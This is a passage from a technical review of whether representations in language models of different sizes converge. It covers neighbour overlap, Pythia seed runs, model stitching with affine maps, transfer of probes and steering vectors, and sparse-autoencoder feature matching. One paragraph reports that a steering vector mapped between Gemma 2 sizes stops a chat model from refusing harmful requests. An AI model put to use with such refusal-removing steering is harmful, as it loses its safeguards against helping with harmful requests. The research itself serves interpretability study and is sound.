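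As models grow, their representations could also become easier to map onto each other, even if their neighbourhoods stay different. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) tested this on images of the same 16,384 objects from two sky surveys that differ in depth, resolution and colour filters. They used image models from five families, in 16 sizes from about 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how much the objects' ten nearest neighbours in one survey overlapped with their neighbours in the other. They then fitted a linear map from the first survey's representations to the second's, using about 13,000 of the objects, and measured the overlap again on the rest.

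The average overlap was 0.022 before the mapping, about seven times the chance level of 0.003, and 0.042 after it. In all five families, overlap rose faster with model size after the mapping than before it. The average difference in slope was 0.007 for each tenfold increase in parameters, or less than one extra shared neighbour in a hundred. Larger models usually have wider representations, which give a linear map more dimensions to use, but the effect remained when the team reduced every representation to 256 dimensions.

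The maps stretched some directions far more than others, and in the median case 4.8% of the directions produced 90% of the gain. This suggests that the two sets of representations share some information but differ in how prominent it is. A linear map can correct for that difference, but a comparison of neighbours can't. The effect was weaker when the team mapped the second survey to the first, and one family then showed the opposite trend.

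This is only indirect evidence about language models. The main experiment compares one model's representations of two surveys, not the representations of two models, and the overlaps are very low. The results do show that the answer can depend on whether the comparison allows a linear map first, so neighbourhood similarity could stay flat as models grow even while one model's activations get better at predicting another's.

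The third follow-up, by Wu and Khosla, compares language models with each other, but "scale" in its title refers to distances within a representation, not model size. They found that agreement was only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours, compared with 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. It rose steadily as the neighbourhoods widened, reaching 0.31 when they covered a fifth of the sentences.

This is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding of convergence in neighbourhoods but little in overall geometry, because Wu and Khosla measured the level of agreement, while Gröger and colleagues measured how it changes with capability. For example, agreement among close neighbours could double from 0.05 to 0.10 as models improve while overall agreement stays at 0.53. Wu and Khosla make the same distinction.

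The study also found that models don't necessarily disagree on sentences about similar subjects. Agreement between models was 0.50 within groups of paraphrases, close to the 0.48 for a varied set of sentences. It was lowest, at 0.33, within groups of sentences that had the same grammatical form but different words. If model size affects agreement on some of these groups more than others, the choice of test sentences could determine whether larger models look more alike. The study pools its 16 models and doesn't test this.

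### Repeated runs at five sizes

The repeated Pythia training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, come closest to the comparison needed to test whether larger models resemble each other more. Researchers have mostly used them to study whether models trained from different seeds agree in their outputs, which is a separate question from whether their representations are similar.

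In the study that introduced these runs, van der Wal and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions and compared each run's answers with those of the original run of the same size. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which the two runs gave the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. With four options, all chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The team suspects that the peak arose because all the runs began by choosing the same wrong answers. They describe the final level as about 0.5 without singling out any size, so this measure gives no clear sign that larger models agree more.

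Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used a finer measure on five of the ten runs at each size. They compared the probabilities that two runs gave to every possible next token, for 4,662 tokens of text from the Pile that the models had not trained on. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / p′(s)],

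where p(s) and p′(s) are the two runs' probabilities for token s. It is zero if the runs make identical predictions and grows as they diverge.

All five sizes went through the same early phases. Until about step 16, every run gave nearly equal probability to every token. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became much more alike as they all learned how common each token is. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they diverged sharply as each began to use context in its own way. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, and the rate increased with model size. Runs of the smallest models didn't, and ended training about as different from each other as they had been at the start.

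Runs can move apart while all of them get better at predicting text. Suppose a sentence continues with "mat" half the time and "floor" the other half. Two untrained models that spread their probability evenly over 50,000 tokens have zero KL divergence from each other, but each has a divergence of about 10 from the true probabilities. If training brings one model to 0.6 for "mat" and 0.4 for "floor", and the other to the reverse, each model's divergence from the truth falls to 0.02, while the divergence between them rises to 0.08.

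The results at 410M may understate the trend because one of the five runs compared was an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten runs at that size, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in their loss and finished with unusually poor accuracy. There were no such outliers at the smaller sizes. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so four of their ten pairs at 410M include seed 3.

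This is good evidence that the outputs of larger models agree more across seeds, at least up to 410M, but weaker evidence that their representations do. Two models that both come close to the true probabilities must also come close to each other, so better prediction eventually makes outputs agree, whether or not the representations are similar. The counterexample by Nielsen and colleagues, in which dissimilar representations give nearly identical predictions, relies on the predictions being nearly certain. Fehlauer and colleagues found especially strong agreement on near-certain tokens, so agreement on those tokens is the weakest evidence of similar representations.

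Runs also agreed more on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they had begun. Bangachev and colleagues found a similar pattern in representations. Among common English words, language models and text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) agreed more closely on the neighbours of the more frequent words. If this also holds between sizes of one family, a similarity score will depend on how many rare words the test text contains, so it would be worth computing the trend with size separately for frequent and rare tokens.

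Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. They tested seven properties, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. Probe accuracy was similar across seeds and developed in nearly the same way at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. They conclude that representations remain similar across seeds.

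Equal probe accuracy shows only that the same information is available in each run. In the earlier example with "cat", "dog", "chat" and "chien", a probe could read both the language and the animal perfectly from either model, but their CKA was 0.22. The team also measured angles between probes, but only across successive checkpoints of one run, not between two seeds. The angles fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training, which shows that each run became more stable but not that different runs learned similar representations.

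Attention heads also provide some evidence. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* tracks heads that focus on the immediately preceding token, in nine runs each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M models. At 16 checkpoints, it measures the strongest such attention in each run while the model processes ten short stories. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 at every size. Runs of the same size developed most alike, and runs of different sizes developed more alike when both models were larger.

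This last result fits the claim but has a simpler explanation. The heads in larger models appeared earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak. A strong rise stands out more clearly from random variation, so two strong rises tend to correlate better than two weak ones. The heads also appeared in considerably different layers, even between seeds, so similar development doesn't mean two models are organised alike.

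None of these studies reports CKA or mutual k-NN between two seeds of the same size, which would be the direct test. The models are public, and the ten runs at each size give 45 pairs to compare. At 410M, 17 of the 45 pairs include at least one of the two outlier runs, so a researcher should report the results with and without those two runs. The 45 scores aren't independent, because each run appears in nine pairs, so the margin of error should be based on ten runs, not 45 pairs.

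The test should also include checkpoints from earlier in training. Accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and fell most at the smallest sizes. If small models are less alike at the end of training, each may have deteriorated in its own way, and comparing them at step 10,000 would help to rule this out. Comparing finished small models with 410M checkpoints that have the same loss would help to separate the effect of size from that of performance. The test could also use a second family, GPT-2, for which van der Wal and colleagues list ten public runs at 124 and 355 million parameters. They also mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design, but their checkpoints are not public.

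### How early each size settles

A model's similarity to its own final state is easier to measure, because it needs only one training run. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) measured it for five Pythia models, from 70M to 2.8B parameters, in *Tending Towards Stability*. At each checkpoint, they recorded what each attention block and multilayer perceptron added to the residual stream, and used linear CKA to compare this with what the same component added at the end of training.

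Larger models settled into their final state earlier in training. A fifth of the way through, the 2.8B model had an average CKA with its final state of 0.8 in the perceptrons and 0.7 in the attention parts, while the 70M and 160M models were at about 0.5. Early layers settled before late ones at every size, and the larger models were ahead mainly because more of their later layers had also settled.

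The team looked for an explanation in the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. For each matrix they computed the effective rank,

ER = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k),

where p_k is the k-th singular value (the amount by which the matrix stretches one of its main directions) divided by the sum of all of them. If a matrix uses all its dimensions equally, its effective rank equals their number, and if it uses only one, its effective rank is 1. In larger models, the matrices used a slightly larger share of their available dimensions, and that share levelled off early. In smaller models it kept falling, especially in the later layers.

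Layers with a high effective rank also tended to settle early. The correlation between these two yes-or-no properties fell from 1.00 in the 70M model to 0.73 in the 2.8B model for attention, and from 0.63 to 0.11 for the perceptrons. The 70M model has only six layers, so its perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Diehl Martinez and colleagues stress that these are correlations and don't show that a low rank causes slow settling.

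Learning rates could also explain part of the difference between sizes. Biderman and colleagues report a peak learning rate of 0.001 for the 70M model and 0.00016 for the 2.8B model. A higher rate makes a model's weights change more at each step, so the small models might have taken longer to settle even if size had no effect of its own. This is more plausible because Van der Wal and colleagues found that the angles between successive probes roughly followed the learning rate during training.

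The deduplicated Pythia-2.8B, the largest model in this study, seems to have settled early in training and stayed stable, but in a representation that the other sizes didn't share. Its middle layers didn't match theirs, and damage to its final checkpoint now looks less likely as the cause, because a damaged checkpoint should not resemble one from much earlier in training, as this one does.

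## Linear maps that carry representations from one size to another

Stitching tests whether one model can work with another's representation, whereas a similarity score only shows whether the two models arrange the same inputs alike. A researcher runs a text through the first layers of one model, converts the activations with a learned map, feeds the result into a later layer of a second model, and measures how well this hybrid predicts the next token. If the mapped activations lack something the remaining layers need, the loss rises. Brown and colleagues point out that CKA can't detect this because it ignores the task.

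The map has to be simple, because a deep network could itself do computation that the source model doesn't. Most studies use an affine map, which multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

### The stitches of Chen and colleagues

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined a smaller model A to a larger model B from the same family. They trained two affine maps together, one from A up to B and one from B down to A:

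T↑(h_A) = h_A P↑ + b↑,  T↓(h_B) = h_B P↓ + b↓.

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same token. The training loss has four parts:

L = MSE(T↑(h_A), h_B) + MSE(T↓(h_B), h_A) + α MSE(T↓(T↑(h_A)), h_A) + α MSE(T↑(T↓(h_B)), h_B),

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two parts make each map reproduce the other model's activations. The last two make the maps undo each other, and the team set α to 1 after trying several values. Next-token prediction plays no part in the training, so a hybrid that predicts text well does so without any practice at it.

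The team paired a layer in the small model with the large model's layer that had the highest SVCCA with it. The paired layers weren't always at the same relative depth. For example, they paired the point after 3 of Pythia-70M's 6 layers with the point after 4 of Pythia-160M's 12. The team trained the maps on 180,000 passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured the losses below on 1,000 further passages.

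| Models, with layers completed before the stitch | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (3 of 6), 160M (4 of 12) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small (6 of 12), medium (10 of 24) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B (20 of 26), 9B (33 of 42) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

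Mapping upward never beat the small model on its own. The GPT-2 hybrid came close, with a loss of 3.08 against 3.07. It ran 6 layers from the small model followed by 14 from the larger one, and those 14 did no better with the small model's activations than the small model's own last 6 layers do. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the hybrid, which fits the GPT-2 result. In Pythia and Gemma the hybrid was worse than either model, with losses 0.39 and 0.76 above the small model's, so the stitch itself must have lost something. Chen and colleagues describe the hybrids' predictions as close to those of the original models, but this overstates the match for Gemma. A gap of 0.76 means that the hybrid typically gave the correct token less than half the probability that Gemma 2B gave it.

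Mapping downward, from the large model's activations to the small model's, raised the small model's loss by 0.61 in Pythia, 0.28 in GPT-2 and 0.21 in Gemma. An affine map therefore can't recover everything in the small model's representation from the large model's, since the small model's later layers would then work as well on the mapped activations as on the original ones. Mapping upward raised the large model's loss by more in each family (0.85, 0.31 and 0.92). This is consistent with larger models representing more, though a downward map also has more inputs to predict from.

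Brown and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between tiny language models of equal size but with different activation functions. They suggested that the models whose activations could be stitched into the others with a smaller drop in performance held more useful information. They also stitched each model to an identical copy of itself, where a perfect map would change nothing. Performance still dropped, and the size of that drop shows how much of a stitching penalty comes from imperfect training of the map.

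The losses in the table are probably higher than the best affine maps would give, because squared error gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. In the middle of Pythia-160M, a single component accounts for most of that variance. A map could reproduce this component well and achieve a low error, yet still distort smaller differences that matter for prediction. The location of the stitch also matters. In *KLAS* (2026), hybrids of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B answered factual questions better when the stitch joined layers with similar next-token predictions than when it joined layers chosen by position. Word overlap with reference answers rose from 0.576 to 0.593 for the smaller hybrids and from 0.631 to 0.645 for the larger ones.

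### The limit on rank and the round trip

An affine map can't fill a space with more dimensions than the one it starts from. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M has 768, so the upward map sends every activation into an affine subspace of at most 512 dimensions. The mapped activations never vary in the other 256 or more directions. If the large model uses those directions to distinguish inputs, no affine map can recover those distinctions from the small model's activations. The subspace covers at most 75% of the larger model's dimensions in the GPT-2 pair and 64% in the Gemma pair.

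Mapping the large model's activations down to the small model's size and back up shows how much loss this limit adds. The last step is the same upward map, so the output lies in the same slice, but none of the small model's layers run. In GPT-2 this round trip adds 0.04 to the large model's loss, compared with 0.31 when the small model supplies the activations. The corresponding figures are 0.15 and 0.85 for Pythia and 0.30 and 0.92 for Gemma. The slice can therefore hold most of what the large model needs, and the rank limit explains at most a third of the loss added by the small model's activations. The rest arises because the upward map sends those activations to the wrong points within the slice.

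Mapping representations from the small model to the large one and back is nearly lossless, with an increase below 1% in all three families. This is almost no evidence about whether the models are similar. One could copy Pythia-70M's 512 numbers into the first 512 places of a 768-number vector, fill the rest with zeros, and delete the zeros on the way back. The round trip would be perfect even if the larger model had random weights. The training loss also rewards the maps for undoing each other. A good result therefore shows only that the upward map preserved the small model's information, not that the large model can use it.

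Mapping the large model's activations to the small model's size and back is only slightly more informative about similarity. It shows that the large model's activations at this layer fit into fewer dimensions, which could be true whatever the small model represents.

### Could the map create the agreement?

The Pythia map has hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, but each output depends on only 512 inputs and the training set has about 92 million tokens, so a map between unrelated activations could explain almost none of the variance by chance. Any chance match would also disappear on the held-out passages. These passages come from the same source as the training text, however, so they don't show how well the map works on other kinds of text.

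A second danger is that the map might exploit weaknesses in the receiving model. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared two ways to train an affine stitch between image classifiers. Task loss matching trains the map so that the hybrid network classifies well, while direct matching trains it so that the mapped activations resemble the receiving network's own. As a basic check, they stitched layers of a single network to each other, expecting each layer to match itself best. Direct matching passed for every layer, but task loss matching identified the right layer only 64% of the time in convolutional networks and 24% in transformers. They attribute this to maps that produce activations unlike any the receiving network normally has, but that still lead it to the right answers.

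Chen and colleagues used direct matching, so this criticism largely doesn't apply to their work. It does apply to training the map on next-token prediction, the obvious way to lower the losses in their table. Direct matching isn't fully reliable either. Balogh and Jelasity found that between transformers trained from different seeds, it identified the corresponding layer only 12% of the time when judged by accuracy, and 25% when judged by distance.

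Shared input is harder to rule out. Even an untrained transformer's activations carry the identity of the current token, and a linear map could use that to predict much of a trained model's activations. Chen and colleagues used random features and random sparse autoencoders as controls. Comparing the trained model's stitching loss with the loss from an untrained Pythia-70M, or from token embeddings alone, would show how much of its performance comes from what it has learned. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which studies image models, uses another control, inserting the same trainable layer into each original model without joining it to another. This helps when a hybrid outperforms the originals, since the extra layer might explain the gain. The language hybrids don't outperform their originals, so the untrained comparison matters more for them.

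### Carrying probes and steering vectors

The maps can also carry single directions between models. A linear probe computes a score w · h from an activation h. Applying the small model's probe to a large-model activation that has been mapped down amounts to using the direction w P↓ᵀ in the large model. A steering vector is added to a model's activations during generation to change its behavior. The small model's steering vector v maps up to v P↑. The constant b↑ drops out because a steering vector is the difference between two activations, and both include the constant once mapped.

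Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight yes-or-no classification tasks. Probes that used the full activation were about as accurate as ones trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder did better than probes on random features on most tasks, but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same mapped features fixed this, so the features still contained the information.

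The team tested steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In each model, they subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on text in another European language, then used the difference to make the model answer English prompts in that language. The table shows what percentage of 163 responses were in the target language, for some of the 20 languages. Without steering, this percentage was never above 1%.

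| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Portuguese | 9 | 62 | 76 | 63 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Hungarian | 2 | 1 | 72 | 6 |
| Average of all 20 | 32 | 22 | 54 | 29 |

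On average, the 9B model responded to the mapped vectors about two thirds as often as to its own. But this average depends heavily on French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, where the mapped vectors worked and the model's own barely did. Over the other 16 languages, its own vectors succeeded 37% of the time and the mapped ones 13%. The results for the four exceptions show that the 9B model has usable directions for these languages that the ordinary method failed to find.

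Chen and colleagues score each language by dividing the mapped vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector and capping the result at 1. The scores cluster near 0 and 1, which they take to mean that transfer works for some languages and fails for others. Some of the clustering comes from the formula, which counts French as a complete success although its uncapped ratio is above 7, and counts languages in which neither vector works as failures.

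The languages that transferred well were mostly those that appear more often in OpenWebText, the text used to train the maps. A map trained on little Czech may lose the direction for Czech even if both models represent it in the same way. Retraining the maps on equal amounts of text in each language would test this. The same problem may explain why vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. The team computed them at the end of a chat prompt, right after special markers that OpenWebText doesn't contain.

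Comparisons between families suggest that probe transfer is a weak test of how similar two models are. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness and sentiment, mapped probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's own above-chance performance, while mapped steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect. The probe transferred better in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this gap is a ceiling effect, because the original probes were nearly perfect, but the probes still transferred better in 9 cases on a scale without a ceiling. If probes transfer this well between models with different designs and training data, their transfer between two sizes of Pythia doesn't show that the sizes are especially alike.

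The maps also explained 48 to 70% of the variance on held-out neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map can therefore pass a test on held-out neutral text and still be poor on the text a researcher wants to study. Some of the loss in steering may come from the map rather than from a difference between the models.

### The transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, turned these observations into a general claim. If two models share a tokenizer and training data, they propose, an affine map approximately converts the activations at some layer of one into those at some layer of the other. Their reasoning starts from a universal set of features. An input activates some of these, which add up to a vector u in a very wide space, and each model stores a compressed copy:

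h_S = P_Sᵀu + b_S,  h_T = P_Tᵀu + b_T,

where S is the source model and T the target. The map from source to target then has the matrix A = P_Tᵀ(P_Sᵀ)⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't invertible.

This derivation assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strength. That assumption is close to the superposition account and conflicts with the idea that small models lack some features. Compressing u into the source model discards some directions, and the pseudoinverse can't restore them, so the map is exact only if the target model discards those directions too or u never varies along them. An exact map from a small model to a large one would mean that the large model stores nothing extra, which the upward losses make doubtful.

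Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map from the feature vectors of a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B to those of one for Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 features. The total error was about 114, which is roughly what chance would give, although it is far below the error for random matrices. If every feature vector has length 1, as is usual, the 2B dictionary has a total size of √16,384 = 128. The 9B vectors have 3,584 dimensions, so a fit to unrelated vectors would explain 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared total and leave an error of 113. Chance-level error is also expected because the fit pairs features by their position in each dictionary, and that order is arbitrary. The random matrices probably gave larger errors because their entries were larger.

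Their steering experiments are stronger. They trained maps between layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model on 10 million tokens. In both directions, a mapped vector that stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests had much the same effect as one found in the target model. On 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes, they steered the 9B model once with its own vector and once with the mapped one, and correlated the resulting preferences between answers. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These figures overstate the agreement between the vectors, because most of the variation between questions exists without any steering, so the preferences would still correlate if both vectors had only weak effects. Correlating the changes that each vector causes would be a better test. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they also added the map's constant to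 the steering vector, which is a mistake because it gives every mapped vector the same irrelevant component.

Bello and colleagues leave open how large a gap in size such transfer can bridge. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) extended it to models that differ in size by a factor of about 140. He found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model less likely to stop and recheck its reasoning, then mapped it to the 8B, 30B and 235B models of the same family at equal relative depth. On 400 mathematics problems, the direction shortened the 1.7B model's output by 30% and the larger models' output by 32%, 30% and 35%, after he tuned the strength for each model. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output slightly longer, so the shortening doesn't come from the maps. On hard competition problems, steering also reduced accuracy at every size, by 7 percentage points in the 1.7B model and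 3 to 6 in the others.

The steering worked even though the maps missed much of the larger models' activity. On fresh text, the map from the 1.7B model explained 44% of the variance in the 8B model's activations and 50% in the 30B model's. Adding a small neural network to the map raised these figures to only 47% and 51%, so slight nonlinearity explains little of what the linear maps missed. Mapping the larger models' activations into the 1.7B model's space and back preserved more of the variance, 58% and 69%. As with GPT-2 and Pythia, the smaller space can hold more of the large model's representation than the maps recover from the small model's activations. A direction can therefore transfer well between two models whose representations only partly match, and successful steering is evidence only about that direction.

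### Maps from token embeddings

Researchers can also build a map without recording any activations. Models with the same tokenizer have embeddings for the same tokens, so the vectors for "cat" in two models form a pair, and the whole vocabulary gives tens of thousands of pairs. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) used a linear map between embeddings to transfer a steering method learned on GPT-2 large to other models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and the method improved the results in all of them.

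In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason such maps work. Within a family, tokens whose embeddings point in similar directions in one model size tend to do so in another. This held for GPT-2 and Llama 3, except for the input embeddings of Llama 3 models that use separate matrices for input and output. It did not hold for Gemma 2. A map fitted only to the output embeddings was enough to carry steering vectors from one size to another.

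The residual stream runs straight to the output matrix, so a vector that points towards the output embeddings of French words will favour French at whichever layer it is added. A steering vector could therefore transfer between two models because they predict the same vocabulary, even if their middle layers differ in other ways. This makes successful steering harder to interpret as evidence about the middle layers. Comparing a map fitted to middle-layer activations with one fitted only to output embeddings, on the same steering task, would show how much of the transfer depends on the middle layers.

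## Whether features found by sparse dictionaries recur across sizes

A linear map can transfer a steering vector between two models without showing which features they share. To estimate how many they share, researchers can train an SAE on each model and check how many features in one SAE's dictionary have a match in the other's. But two SAEs trained on the same model also differ in the features they learn. If a feature of Pythia-160M has no match in a dictionary for Pythia-1.4B, the larger model may lack the feature, or the dictionary may not include it.

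### How far two dictionaries of one model agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one multilayer perceptron in Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors, which detect features, and once using the decoder vectors, which write them into the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had about 131,000 features each.

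The share of features with a match grows only slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Matched features were easier to describe on average, but some unmatched ones were also meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in another dictionary was unrelated to them.

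These rates set a practical ceiling for comparisons across sizes, since SAEs from two different models are unlikely to match better than SAEs from the same model. The ceiling depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Many recent SAEs use TopK, which keeps the k most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. These agreed less than SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity (an L1 penalty), as Cunningham and colleagues' were. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, found over 90% of features in common.

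Dictionary size also changes which features appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features lowered the error because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others raised it because they duplicated features already there.

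Larger dictionaries also combined features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active at a time, which the sparsity rule favours. Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second SAE on the first one's feature vectors. The second SAE broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a small model's dictionary has "blue" and "square" while a large model's has "blue square", a search for matching features could fail even though both models represent colour and shape in the same way.

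Groups of features may be more reproducible than single ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features without a match in a second SAE still reflect low-dimensional structure that recurs. For example, two SAEs can find the same plane in a representation but describe it with different pairs of directions. The unmatched features mostly responded to rare surface forms and individually had little effect, while recurring features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

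### Very large activations and the most important features

The features that seem most important can be the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked each feature by how much the model's loss rose when they removed it from the SAE's reconstruction. In Pythia-1.4B, only 6% of the 50 most important features had a match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with 62.9% of all features in the dictionary.

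They traced this to the massive activations that put nearly all the variance in the middle layers on one principal component. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that component in many ways. Let its direction be v and its strength a. One feature pointing along v, active at strength a, reproduces it exactly. So do two features tilted 60 degrees from v on opposite sides, each active at strength a, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't favour the one-feature solution, and the features can tilt in different directions from seed to seed. Removing one tilted feature leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. The resulting error is as large as the whole component, which makes the removed feature look very important.

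An L1 penalty favours the single feature because its activity is a, while the two tilted features have a total activity of 2a. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for Pythia-1.4B, the match rate between two seeds rose from 10% to 94% among the 50 most important features. They could also remove the dominant component before training and add it back to the output. The table shows the percentage of features with a match in another seed's dictionary, with and without this removal.

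| Model | Whole dictionary | Whole dictionary, component removed | Top 50 | Top 50, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 46.5 | 13.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 58.7 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 61.1 | 4.0 | 95.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1 | 60.6 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Among the top 50 features in Pythia, reproducibility falls from 47.5% to 4% as models grow, but it rises from 81% to 95.5% when the dominant component is removed. A study that compared only the most important features of two Pythia sizes could therefore find almost no matches even if the models were similar. The same comparison in Gemma would find many more matches because its dominant component is weaker.

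Removing very large activations barely improves the match rate for the whole dictionary, and in Pythia even lowers it slightly, so these activations don't explain the general disagreement between seeds. The training method matters more, since the match rate for Pythia-1.4B's whole dictionary was 83.9% with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

The whole-dictionary rates are higher for the larger Pythia models, whereas Paulo and Belrose found more agreement in smaller models. One possible reason is that Delisle and Tan counted only features active on more than about one token in a thousand. This cutoff keeps 98% of the dictionary for Pythia-70M but only 56% for Pythia-6.9B. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features were the least likely to recur, so excluding them would raise the larger model's rate.

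### Matching features between Pythia and Gemma sizes

The most detailed comparison across sizes is by Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They didn't expect every feature to recur. Their hypothesis was that the features two dictionaries have in common are arranged alike in both models, so that if "king" lies close to "queen" in one model, it does in the other too. To test this, they:

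1. ran the same 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text through both models and recorded how active each feature was on every token
2. paired each feature in the smaller model's dictionary with the feature in the larger model's dictionary whose activity correlated with it most strongly
3. dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs in which either feature was most active on punctuation, spaces or special markers, and pairs whose five most activating tokens had no word in common
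4. dropped pairs in which several features had the same partner
5. compared the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs using SVCCA and RSA.

Here the rows of the two tables are features instead of inputs, so the scores measure whether features have similar positions relative to one another in the two models. As a baseline, the team shuffled the pairs and recomputed the scores.

One study compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of 32,768 features, and Gemma 2 2B with 9B, using dictionaries of 16,384. For nearly all pairs of layers in the Pythia models except the first, the real pairing of features scored significantly higher than shuffled pairings. The middle layers matched best. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of the 9B model, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was only 0.195, but still far above its baseline of 0.0004.

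The main directions of the two sets of features therefore line up fairly well, but the distances between features agree much less. The low RSA may partly result from high dimensionality. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, and at the 2B model's width of 2,304 this distance typically varies by only about 1%. RSA ranks these nearly equal distances, so small chance overlaps between unrelated features can outweigh real similarities in which features are closely related.

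To study particular subjects, the team selected features whose most strongly activating tokens included words from a list, such as "joy" and "fear" for emotions. The table shows the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M.

| Group | Feature pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
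| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

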